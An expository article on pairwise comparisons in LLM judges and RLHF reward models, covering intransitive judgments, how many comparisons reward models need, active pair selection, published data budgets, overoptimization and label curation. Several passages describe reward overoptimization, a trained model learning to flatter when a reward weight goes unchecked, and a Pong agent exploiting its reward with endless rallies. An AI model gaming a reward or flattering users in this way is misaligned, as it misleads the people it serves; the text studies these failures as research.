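Most inconsistencies in newer judges come from near ties, according to one study. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 mini, on school texts and student essays that people had already rated. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the study counted contradictory answers as a tie. For every judge, 0.0% of triples were strict cycles, to one decimal place. Most inconsistencies had the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C". This happens if a judge can detect only large differences, since two small differences can add up to a large one.

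These inconsistencies were a poor predictor of how well a judge could rank. On the school texts, 27% of Gemma 3 4B's triples were inconsistent in this way, compared with 10% of GPT-5.4 nano's. Yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the human ratings (0.68 and 0.69). A judge's consistency on pairs that people rated far apart predicted its accuracy much better.

Having few cycles doesn't prove that a judge is reliable either. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) that a judge could pick a random order on each run and answer every comparison consistently with it. There would be no cycles, but the rankings from different runs would be unrelated. They asked three small language models to prioritize homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen 2.5 7B gave the most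 similar rankings from one run to the next.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the number of items, n, grew. A Bradley-Terry model with a fixed gap between neighbors predicts that the share falls roughly as 1/n². The difference isn't good evidence against one score per item, because their smaller sets were random samples from the larger ones. Random samples have, on average, the same share of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever produced the choices, including a Bradley-Terry model.

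### Language models' own choices

Chawla and colleagues looked for violations of strong transitivity in the choices of seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In four separate tasks, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

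For each triple, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the top item's win rate against the bottom one fell short of what strong transitivity requires. To estimate the shortfall from sampling alone, they fitted a rising curve that links differences in Borda score to win rates, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case, and the excess remained when they held the prompt and order fixed.

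The excess varied widely. With the prompt and order fixed, it was typically 9 percentage points per triple for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway-car dilemmas, but 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The smallest excesses are weak evidence against a single order, because even a trivial misfit becomes statistically significant with many repeated answers, and because replacing differences in score with differences in Borda score is an approximation that works best when the scores are close together.

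Some violations were cycles. When choosing whom to sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B tended to pick a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favored picking the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model may switch between several consistent rankings from one answer to the next, so its combined answers behave like the votes in Condorcet's example. A mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. For DeepSeek-R1 14B in the city task, Denver came third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the dominant ranking. This looks more like confusion about a fact than a clash of values. The results are also consistent with correlated noise, which could also explain why Arena votes between related models are so decisive.

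## How can a reward model learn from pairs that are each compared once?

In RLHF, an annotator typically compares two new answers to a prompt only once, and a single vote is weak evidence of which answer most readers prefer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that chess has far more games than players, while RLHF has about as many comparisons as answers. Ten thousand comparisons of new answers involve 20,000 answers in 10,000 unconnected pairs. If each answer had a separate score, the maximum-likelihood estimate would put every winner infinitely far above its loser, and the result for one pair would not help to score the answers in any other.

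A reward model gets around this by calculating scores from features that many answers share.

### How votes on different pairs inform one another

Suppose that including an everyday analogy raises an answer's score by the same amount on every prompt. We collect one vote on each of 263 pairs, all from different prompts, in which the two answers differ only in whether they include an analogy. If the answer with the analogy has a 60% chance of winning each vote, these votes are as informative as 263 votes on a single 60–40 pair. They are enough to detect the preference with 90% power, and the estimated effect of an analogy is about 0.4 units of score, give or take 0.25. That estimate also applies to pairs nobody has voted on.

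Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the average, over all votes, of

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))],

where r is the model's score for an answer to its prompt. The expression in square brackets is the Bradley-Terry probability of the vote, so this is maximum likelihood again. A vote to which the model gave a 90% chance adds 0.11 to the total, and one to which it gave a 10% chance adds 2.3.

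The simplest reward is linear in d features, r = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The difference between two answers' scores is then a weighted sum of the differences in their features. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of RLHF that fitting the weights amounts to a logistic regression on these feature differences. In a language model, the features can be the numbers in its last layer after it has read the prompt and the answer. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score. They usually train the rest of the network too, so the features also change.

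Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, and *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes that a reward model's zero can differ from prompt to prompt. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

### How many comparisons a linear reward needs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze the case in which the features are fixed and the scores are bounded. They prove that the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted score gap, over the pairs in the data, is at most

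constant × √((d + ln(1/f)) / N),

with failure probability f. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

For close pairs, the standard large-sample approximation gives a typical error of 2√(d/N) in log-odds, where d is the number of features and N is the number of comparisons. Reducing the error to 0.2, which is 35 Elo points or five percentage points of win rate, takes about 100 comparisons per feature. The feature counts for language models below come from Liu and colleagues.

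| Source of the features | Number of features | Comparisons for a typical error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, each with its own score | 99 | 9,900 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 77,000 |
| Llama 7B | 4,096 | 410,000 |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 1.2 million |

Ranking is the special case in the first row, where every item has its own feature. Scoring each answer separately in this way fails in RLHF if each comparison brings two new answers, because d then grows as fast as N and the error never shrinks.

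The numbers in the other rows may be much too high. Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful text to vary mostly in a few directions, so the effective d could be far smaller than the size of the layer.

### Answers the data don't cover

The bound applies to score gaps like those in the data. Suppose a reward has two features, analogies and flattery:

r = w₁ × (analogy) + w₂ × (flattery).

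If none of the compared answers flatters the reader, the difference in flattery is zero in every pair, and the loss is the same whether w₂ is −5, 0 or 5. A million votes on pairs that differ in analogies would determine w₁ to within 0.004 and leave w₂ unknown. This does no harm as long as the trained model doesn't flatter either, but training favors answers that score highly, so if w₂ happens to be positive, the model may learn to flatter.

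Features that seldom differ within a pair cause a milder version of the problem. If flattery differs in 1% of 10,000 pairs, only about 100 votes help estimate its weight, and the standard error is about 0.2, compared with 0.02 for a feature that differs in every pair. The original model therefore has to produce answers that differ in each feature fairly often, not just be able to produce them in principle.

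*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed by any method that learns only from pairs sampled from the original model. The worse those pairs cover the answers a good model would give, the higher the bound. The remedy is to keep sampling new pairs from the model as it improves, so that the comparisons cover the kinds of answers it now gives.

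### Why the plain estimate can fail

Suppose annotators cast 10,000 votes between answers P and Q, and P wins 60% of them. They cast only one vote between P and an unusual answer, R. R is actually one unit worse than P, so it has a 27% chance of winning that vote. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives R the highest score allowed, and a model trained to maximize the score will choose R. The average loss therefore stays at 0.27 units or more, however many votes annotators cast between P and Q.

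Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen with linear rewards. In a case with four possible answers, choosing by the plain estimate loses at least 0.1 on average for every N above 1. A pessimistic estimate loses an amount that shrinks as 1/√N. It works as follows:

1. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood.
2. Find all the other weights that are still consistent with the votes, at the chosen level of confidence.
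3. For each policy (a rule for answering prompts), find the lowest average score that any of these weights would give it, relative to a reference answer.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest score is highest.

When P is the reference, its score is exactly zero. At 95% confidence, one win out of one is consistent with a true win rate as low as 5%, so R's lowest score is −2.9. Q's lowest score is also below zero, so the method chooses P. A reference that resembles the most common answers in the data works best, because the votes then measure fairly well how far other answers are from it.

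The pessimistic method does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover. It can therefore nearly match the best policy without data on every possible answer, as long as the data cover the answers that policy gives.

Developers can't easily carry out step 2 for a neural network. Instead, when they train the language model on the scores, they usually penalize it for moving away from the original model. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a justification for this. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) goes further and proves that the plain estimate is good enough with such a penalty.

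The two results are compatible because the penalty limits how often the trained model can give an answer like R. If scores lie between −B and B, and η is one divided by the strength of the penalty, a formula in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) implies that training can make an answer at most e^(2ηB) times as common as it was in the original model. When ηB is 1, an answer that the original model gives once in 10,000 times can appear at most about seven times in 10,000. When ηB is 5, the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which is too high to prevent the trained model from giving that answer every time.

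### Near-ties and lopsided pairs

Votes on close pairs give the most information about score gaps, since a vote with win probability p carries p(1 − p) of information. But a reward model learns feature weights, and the effect of a feature's weight is clearer in pairs that differ more in that feature. The next table gives the number of votes needed to measure one feature's weight with a standard error of 5%, if the feature produces the same score gap in every pair.

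| Score gap | Win probability | Information about the gap | Votes needed to measure the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 2,000 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 910 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

The most useful pairs are fairly clear ones, in which the better answer wins about nine times in ten. Very lopsided pairs are less useful and also sensitive to errors. At a true win rate of 99.3%, an error rate of only 1% more than doubles the number of upsets (comparisons that the worse answer wins), and the estimate depends almost entirely on those upsets.

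Near-ties also make it harder to choose the best answer to each prompt. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes how clear preferences are with a number α, which is near 0 if the best answer is often almost tied with another and near 1 if it hardly ever is. The paper's bound on the loss from choosing the wrong answer is proportional to the scores' squared error, raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). Cutting the bound to a tenth requires the squared error to fall 1,000-fold when α is 0, 100-fold when α is 0.5 and 10-fold as α approaches 1. The 1,000-fold figure is higher than necessary, because the loss on a prompt can't exceed the combined errors in two answers' scores, which is enough to lower the figure to 100-fold.

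Lopsided pairs have received more attention because they make many theoretical guarantees extremely weak. For a large gap D, p(1 − p) is about e^(−D). Many proofs treat every vote as if it came from the most lopsided pair possible, which multiplies the error bound by about e^R, where R is the range of the scores. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, calculate that this factor exceeds 22,000 for scores between −5 and 5.

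Real datasets are rarely that bad. If half the pairs are close and the other half are too lopsided to be informative, the number of comparisons needed only doubles, as long as the close pairs vary the same features.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that good answers are hard to rank if they are only ever compared with answers from a much weaker model. Suppose two good answers score 5 and 6 units above a weak one. They beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and telling those rates apart takes about 10,800 votes. Comparing the two good answers directly takes about 50 votes.

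### Avoiding the exponential factor

Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by replacing the weaker opponent in stages. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, trains a model against answers from a fixed opponent, makes the result the next opponent, and repeats this about R times. Each stage improves the opponent by at least a constant amount, so the comparisons don't stay lopsided. For an average loss of at most ε, it needs a number of comparisons of order

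d × R⁷ / ε²,

ignoring logarithms. This avoids exponential growth, but R⁷ is not small. At R = 10 it is 10 million, while e^R is 22,000, and it becomes the smaller of the two only when R is above about 21.

The experiments are more encouraging than the formula, though the effects are modest. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, using a reward model to choose the preferred answer in each pair. When both answers came from the current model, its win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0% after the second round to 91.2% after the third. When one answer came from the starting model, the win rate rose from 86.8% to 89.4%. In the main tests, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3% after three rounds, compared with 72.4% for ordinary sampling and 73.0% for an earlier exploration method.

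Two papers from September 2026 remove the exponential factor from the main term of the regret for general reward functions, not only linear ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, pick the answer with the highest estimated score, then pair it with one that also seems good but whose gap from the first is still uncertain. Ben Yahmed and colleagues choose both answers at once, adding the estimated scores to a bonus for uncertainty about the gap. In both cases the exponential factor remains in a term that matters less as comparisons accumulate, but with a realistic budget that term could still be the larger one. All these guarantees also depend on choosing the pairs during training, so they don't apply to a dataset that is already fixed.

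### What deep-network bounds add

A reward model that trains all its layers isn't linear in fixed features. Luo and colleagues prove a bound for deep networks that doesn't assume linearity. They separate the error due to limited data from the error due to the network's inability to represent the true reward, and show how the network's width and depth should grow to balance the two. When α is 0.5, their bound on the loss is the square root of a quantity whose main part shrinks as

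N^(−β/(d + 2β)),

where d is now the number of inputs and β measures how smooth the true reward is.

This bound doesn't give a usable number of comparisons. With 10 inputs and β = 2, halving that part of the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons. With 768 inputs, it takes about 10¹¹⁶ times as many. The bound has to cover every reward function of the given smoothness, including ones that vary in all 768 directions at once, and it doesn't account for what the network learned before it saw any votes. Its constants are also unspecified. The linear bound isn't a safe substitute. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* cautions that it doesn't automatically apply when the features are trained too. If the network can't represent the true reward, some of the error may remain however many comparisons there are. Developers therefore have to measure how accuracy improves with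 more data.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Generating answers usually costs much less than having people judge them, so developers can generate many pairs and send only the most useful ones to annotators. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair whose difference in features is least covered by past comparisons. In a similar approach, called D-optimal design, developers choose the whole set of pairs that most reduces the joint uncertainty about all the weights.

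In the flattery example, 1% of pairs differ in flattery. A developer could pick out 5,000 such pairs from 500,000 unlabeled ones and use half of its 10,000 votes on them. This would cut the standard error of flattery's weight from 0.2 to about 0.03 and raise the standard errors for other features by at most about 40%.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects pairs in large batches this way, so that annotators don't have to wait for the model to update after every vote. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead favors pairs whose answers have nearly equal scores. This is good advice when the two answers differ a lot in ways that cancel out, such as when one has a helpful analogy and the other has a clearer structure. But two answers can also have nearly equal scores because they are nearly identical, and a vote on such a pair gives the model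 almost no information.

Active selection can also do worse than random selection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested it on 12 simulated control tasks, with comparisons made by a program that always preferred the behavior with the higher true reward. On two of the tasks, choosing the pairs on which plausible reward models disagreed did so much worse than choosing pairs at random that active selection looked worse overall.

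Annotators can also rank several answers to each prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI split such rankings into pairs and treated the pairs as separate votes. Zhu and colleagues prove that this works, but that fitting the rankings directly is more efficient in large samples. In their bound for the split method, the sample size is the number of rankings, so a ranking of four answers doesn't count as six independent votes.

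### Picking the best of several candidates

Developers often generate several answers to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. This is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidate answers, not the number of comparisons. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the number of candidates has two opposite effects.

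More candidates make the learned score gaps wider. If the losing answer is a fresh random one, an answer at the 90th percentile of quality scores about 0.6 above the median answer with two candidates and 8.8 above it with 16. Wider gaps make estimation errors less likely to reverse the order of two answers. The size of a learned gap therefore depends on how developers built the dataset as well as on how strongly people prefer one answer to the other.

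But with more candidates, below-median answers are rarely compared with each other. With two candidates, both answers are below median quality in a quarter of pairs. With 16, both are below it only if all 16 candidates are, which happens on average once in 65,536 prompts. The data then contain very little information about which of two below-median answers is better.

In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues found that more candidates helped when there were few comparisons. From 8,192 comparisons upwards, two candidates did at least as well as any larger number, and at 131,072 they were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than eight. With real prompts and answers judged by a large reward model, 2,048 comparisons with 16 candidates gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with two. In this experiment, using fewer candidates never overtook using more.

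The learned reward was a linear function of the 4,096 features in the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Since 2,048 comparisons were enough to learn something useful about 4,096 weights, the effective number of features was probably much smaller than 4,096. The judge made no mistakes, though, and human votes would be noisier.

Whether the fourfold saving in comparisons is real depends on how much work it takes to find the best of 16 answers. A tournament takes 15 comparisons; Pukdee and colleagues give the number as log₂ 16 = 4, which is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, 2,048 prompts would need about 31,000 votes, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with two candidates. Using 16 candidates saves effort only if an annotator can pick the best one at a glance, with less effort than four ordinary comparisons take, as may be possible with images.

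The quality of the candidates also matters, and better candidates can make worse training data. Pukdee and colleagues found that, for a reward model meant to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, adding low-scoring candidates improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced it.

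## How many comparisons do RLHF projects use, and what do more of them buy?

Published projects have used as few as 700 comparisons, for teaching a simulated robot one task, and as many as 26 million, for training a general reward model. More comparisons usually gave a better reward model, but each extra one helped less than the last, and badly labeled pairs added almost nothing.

### Published budgets

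Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They collected 700 votes per robot task and 5,500 per game. Contractors took three to five seconds per vote, so collecting the votes for one game took about five hours. So few votes were enough partly because each reward model had to judge only one task, and the robots' true rewards were simple functions of distances, positions and velocities.

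A reward model for text has to judge far more varied answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). To train InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Meta collected more than a million for *Llama 2* (2023).

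Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) study how data affects training. Both use a large reward model, called a gold reward model, in place of human judges.

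| Project | Comparisons | Votes per pair | Who voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | One | Contractors, sometimes the researchers |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 64,832 | Usually one | At least 21 contractors |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 33,000 rankings | Usually one ranking per prompt | About 40 contractors |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 162,000 | One | Crowdworkers |
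| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | 100,000 | One | A 6-billion-parameter reward model |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | More than 1 million | One | Paid annotators |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 26 million, from 40 million | Several model votes on relabeled pairs | People and language models |
| Aouad and colleagues, 2026 | 300,000 | One | A 70-billion-parameter reward model |

These counts aren't directly comparable. The InstructGPT rankings split into between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. A ranking of nine answers makes 36 pairs but carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about as much as 18 error-free votes. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset as separate votes, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

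Anthropic's total excludes some of its crowdworkers' votes. It dropped ties and the weakest preferences and gave every remaining vote equal weight, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build such datasets. Dropping near-ties makes the remaining votes more lopsided, so a reward model fitted to them may exaggerate the gaps between answers. Each conversation produced about four comparisons, and the reward models had already trained on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the public release, counts 118,263 helpfulness comparisons for training and 6,240 for testing.

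The number of people varies much less than the number of votes. InstructGPT's preferences came from about 40 contractors, and collecting more votes from them doesn't average out their personal tastes. The PRISM dataset is an exception, with 1,500 people in 75 countries, according to Liu and colleagues' survey of RLHF.

### How accuracy grows with the number of votes

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore added a little over 3%. If that rate continued, another 10% would take about 35 million comparisons. Meta also found that accuracy was still rising with more data when it trained its final reward models for *Llama 2*.

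The rate can't continue forever, because people disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Even a reward model with the exact win probability for every pair would sometimes mispredict a single vote, and this agreement rate puts its best possible accuracy between 72.6% and 84%. It would be 72.6% if the contractors were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if they split 84–16 on every pair.

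InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the votes of contractors who had supplied their training data. The highest accuracy possible, given that contractors disagree with each other, could have been barely higher or more than 11 percentage points higher. Collecting several votes on each pair in a sample would narrow this range.

For that test, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups, trained models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy on the new group was 69.6%, about three points lower than on the groups used for training. So most of what the models learned also applied to other contractors hired for the same project. The test is weaker evidence of how well the models predicted the wider public's preferences.

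Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three contractors' votes raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one vote per pair so that they could label more pairs.

### Overoptimization

A reward model predicts votes, and developers also use it to search for answers that it scores highly. This search also finds answers that it scores too highly by mistake. Raising the learned score therefore improves true quality at first but eventually lowers it, a problem researchers call overoptimization.

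To measure this, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of them. They chose answers that scored well on a proxy, or trained a model to write such answers, and checked how the gold model scored them. As they pushed the proxy's score higher, the gold score rose and then fell.

They measured the amount of optimization by K, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized model's answers and the original model's. If a developer generates many candidates and picks the one the proxy likes best, K is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, minus one. That is 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates and 10 nats for 60,000. For this method, the gold score followed

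gain = √K × (α − β√K),

where α sets the initial rate of improvement and β how quickly the improvement runs out. The gain peaks at √K = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula linking α and β to the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, while training once on four times as many helped substantially, so the proxies were limited by data rather than by training. Larger proxies didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to do clearly better than chance, although this contradicted some of the team's other internal results.

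Random error explains part of the effect. Suppose an answer's learned score is its true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. If an answer scores two units above average, its expected true quality is only one unit above average. More comparisons reduce the noise, so a larger share of the apparent gain is real.

But noise of this kind can't make true quality fall as the learned score rises. That happens only if the reward model is wrong in some other way, for instance about answers unlike any in its data. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the votes for the game Pong at the start of training, for example, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Votes on the player's new behavior fixed this, though more votes on the early clips might not have.

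Overoptimization also occurs with human judges. Stiennon and colleagues optimized summaries to different degrees against an early reward model, then asked people to compare them with summaries written by the Reddit posters. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, and eventually people tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highly.

### A law for the value of more comparisons

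Aouad and colleagues propose the formula that Gao and colleagues couldn't find. The best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln N and K),

where N is the number of comparisons (M in their paper) and K is now the divergence budget, the furthest that developers allow the model to move from the original.

The proof assumes that each possible answer's true reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Under these assumptions, two limits apply.

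- N comparisons involve at most 2N different answers, of which about 2pN are relevant to the prompt. The votes reveal nothing about any other answer, so its expected reward is just the average. The best of 2pN normal draws is about σ√(2 ln(2pN)) above average, and no method can beat that.
- A model within K nats of the original can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. Picking the best of many candidates shows why. Its gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, and K grows with the logarithm itself.

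To show that a gain of this size is possible, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2N) answers once, which uses at most N votes, and choose the relevant answer with the most wins. This is the best of about p√(2N) draws instead of 2pN. The logarithm of a square root is half the original logarithm, so for large N the guaranteed gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy votes don't change the result for large N, because each answer takes part in many comparisons and its share of wins becomes reliable.

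The law also suggests that the optimization budget, K, should grow with ln(pN), since a smaller budget leaves information unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the upper limit would justify considering a hundred times as many candidates, while the guaranteed result would justify ten times as many.

Going from 10,000 comparisons to 1 million raises √(ln N) by about 22%, from 3.03 to 3.72. If K is the smaller of the two quantities, the extra comparisons don't raise the limit.

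The theorem isn't convincing as a limit on real reward models. It assumes that a vote on two answers reveals nothing about a third, but reward models learn from features that many answers share. With a modest number of features, enough comparisons would determine their weights, and after that only K would limit the gain. The case for the law therefore depends mostly on the experiment.

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Arena users and generated 600 answers to each, which made 300 separate pairs per prompt. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had it pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any number of answers.

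For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln N) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for ln N, 80% for √N and 57% for a straight line. The gains therefore clearly don't grow in proportion to N or √N, but the results for this proxy are too close to distinguish √(ln N) from ln N. For the two larger proxies, √(ln N) fitted significantly better when the votes were noiseless. With noisy votes, √(ln N) explained 95% to 96% of the variation, and ln N did slightly better for the smallest proxy.

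The choice between these two curves makes only a moderate difference to a developer. If the √(ln N) curve continued, increasing the data from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add 59% as much as the increase from 600 to 300,000 did, compared with 74% if the ln N curve continued.

Going from 10,000 comparisons to 1 million raises √(ln N) by 22%, but the gain doesn't necessarily rise by 22%, because the fitted curves include a constant. By the fitted curve, that increase in comparisons adds about two thirds as much to the gain as going from 600 to 300,000.

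These numbers may not hold for human data, because the votes came from a model with one fixed set of preferences. In the noisy version, a third of the votes differed from the noiseless ones, but the noise was independent from pair to pair, whereas people have shared biases and lasting differences in taste. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, human votes ranged from half as useful to just as useful as votes from a program that knew the true reward, except in one task where they were more useful. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

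They also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each. Their 10,000-comparison point covers only about 33 prompts, while InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings covered 33,000 prompts. Results might improve faster or slower with one pair per prompt. They used the gold reward model to find where each proxy's gain peaked. A developer relying on people would have to collect more votes to find that peak.

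### More pairs or better labels?

The Skywork project offers the strongest evidence that the quality of labels can matter more than their number. In an early version of the dataset, training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not improve on the team's initial reward model. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on just 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early dataset, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, on the average of six benchmarks.

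The curation had two stages. In the first, people checked labels and the team trained a reward model. The team then looked for the kinds of pairs the reward model got wrong and had several language models label more pairs of those kinds, showing them similar pairs that people had already labeled. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, the team used the reward model and the language models to sort through the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human help, keeping or correcting each label depending on whether the models agreed with it.

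Human work made the largest difference in a test of the first round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. A further test compared ways of doing the human work:

| What the annotators had | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
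| Also search engines, language models and other tools | 3.2 points |

The annotators labeled a different set of pairs for each row, and reward models trained on the three sets beforehand already differed by up to 0.6 points. So the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain probably isn't. An annotator who checks the facts may be worth several who only read the answers, though each vote costs more.

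The team had to process a much larger collection to get the 290,000 pairs, so the project still needed a lot of data. Quantity also mattered after curation. On the same six benchmarks, the 70-billion-parameter model averages 73%, while the released 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, trained on 26 million curated pairs, averages 86%. The base model matters too. Among Skywork models trained on the same 26 million pairs, the average over seven benchmarks ranges from 71% for the smallest to 86% for the best.

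Stiennon and colleagues found that removing votes that contractors cast with low confidence made their reward model less accurate, and that leaving out the contractors who agreed least with others didn't help.

The two results are compatible if the bad labels were bad in different ways. Suppose a developer has some votes with a 10% error rate and can add an equal number of worse votes whose errors are independent. The extra votes shrink the average margin but double the sample. For a close pair, adding them helps as long as their error rate is below about 33%. Stiennon and colleagues had trained their contractors and monitored them closely, so even the less confident votes may have had an error rate below that.

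Many of the labels in Skywork's public sources came from language models, which can share the same mistakes, so adding more labels doesn't necessarily cancel those mistakes out. Some labels marked the worse response as the better one. When the team reversed labels in the discarded pool and added those pairs to the training data, the best model's average score rose from 85.8% to 88.6%.

Filtering by agreement can remove honest minority votes along with mistakes, which makes people's preferences look more uniform than they are. These scores may not reflect this problem.

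### What benchmark accuracy can show

Reward-model benchmarks measure how often a model picks the answer that people or an objective check identified as better. If accuracy on new pairs is still rising as developers add comparisons, more would probably help. If it has leveled off, the model may have learned all it can, people may disagree too much for accuracy to go higher, or the extra labels may be poor, as with Skywork's 12 million uncurated pairs.

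High accuracy also doesn't guarantee good results once developers optimize against the score. Suppose a reward model is right about almost everything but gives an extremely high score to one kind of bad answer, which makes up one answer in 1,000. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Even a test on 10,000 pairs probably wouldn't reveal it. But if a developer generates 1,000 candidates and picks the highest-scoring one, it will be one of these bad answers 63% of the time.

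Evidence from real benchmarks is similar. Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared 31 open reward models and found that raising the score on RewardBench, long the standard test, from about 80% to over 90% didn't consistently improve results on other benchmarks. The 70-billion-parameter model that Skywork overtook scored 95% on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the two answers, it scored 92% on easy pairs and 54% on hard ones, where style favors the worse answer.

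*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained two kinds of reward model on the same preference data. One gave each answer a score, and the other compared two answers in words before naming the better one. The second kind was much better at ranking answers on two benchmarks, but most of its advantage disappeared when it was used to train a language model. The researchers then based the training signal on how answers ranked against each other instead of on the reward model's stated probabilities, which raised the trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 35.8% to 41.3%. Using existing comparisons better can therefore help even when no new ones are available.

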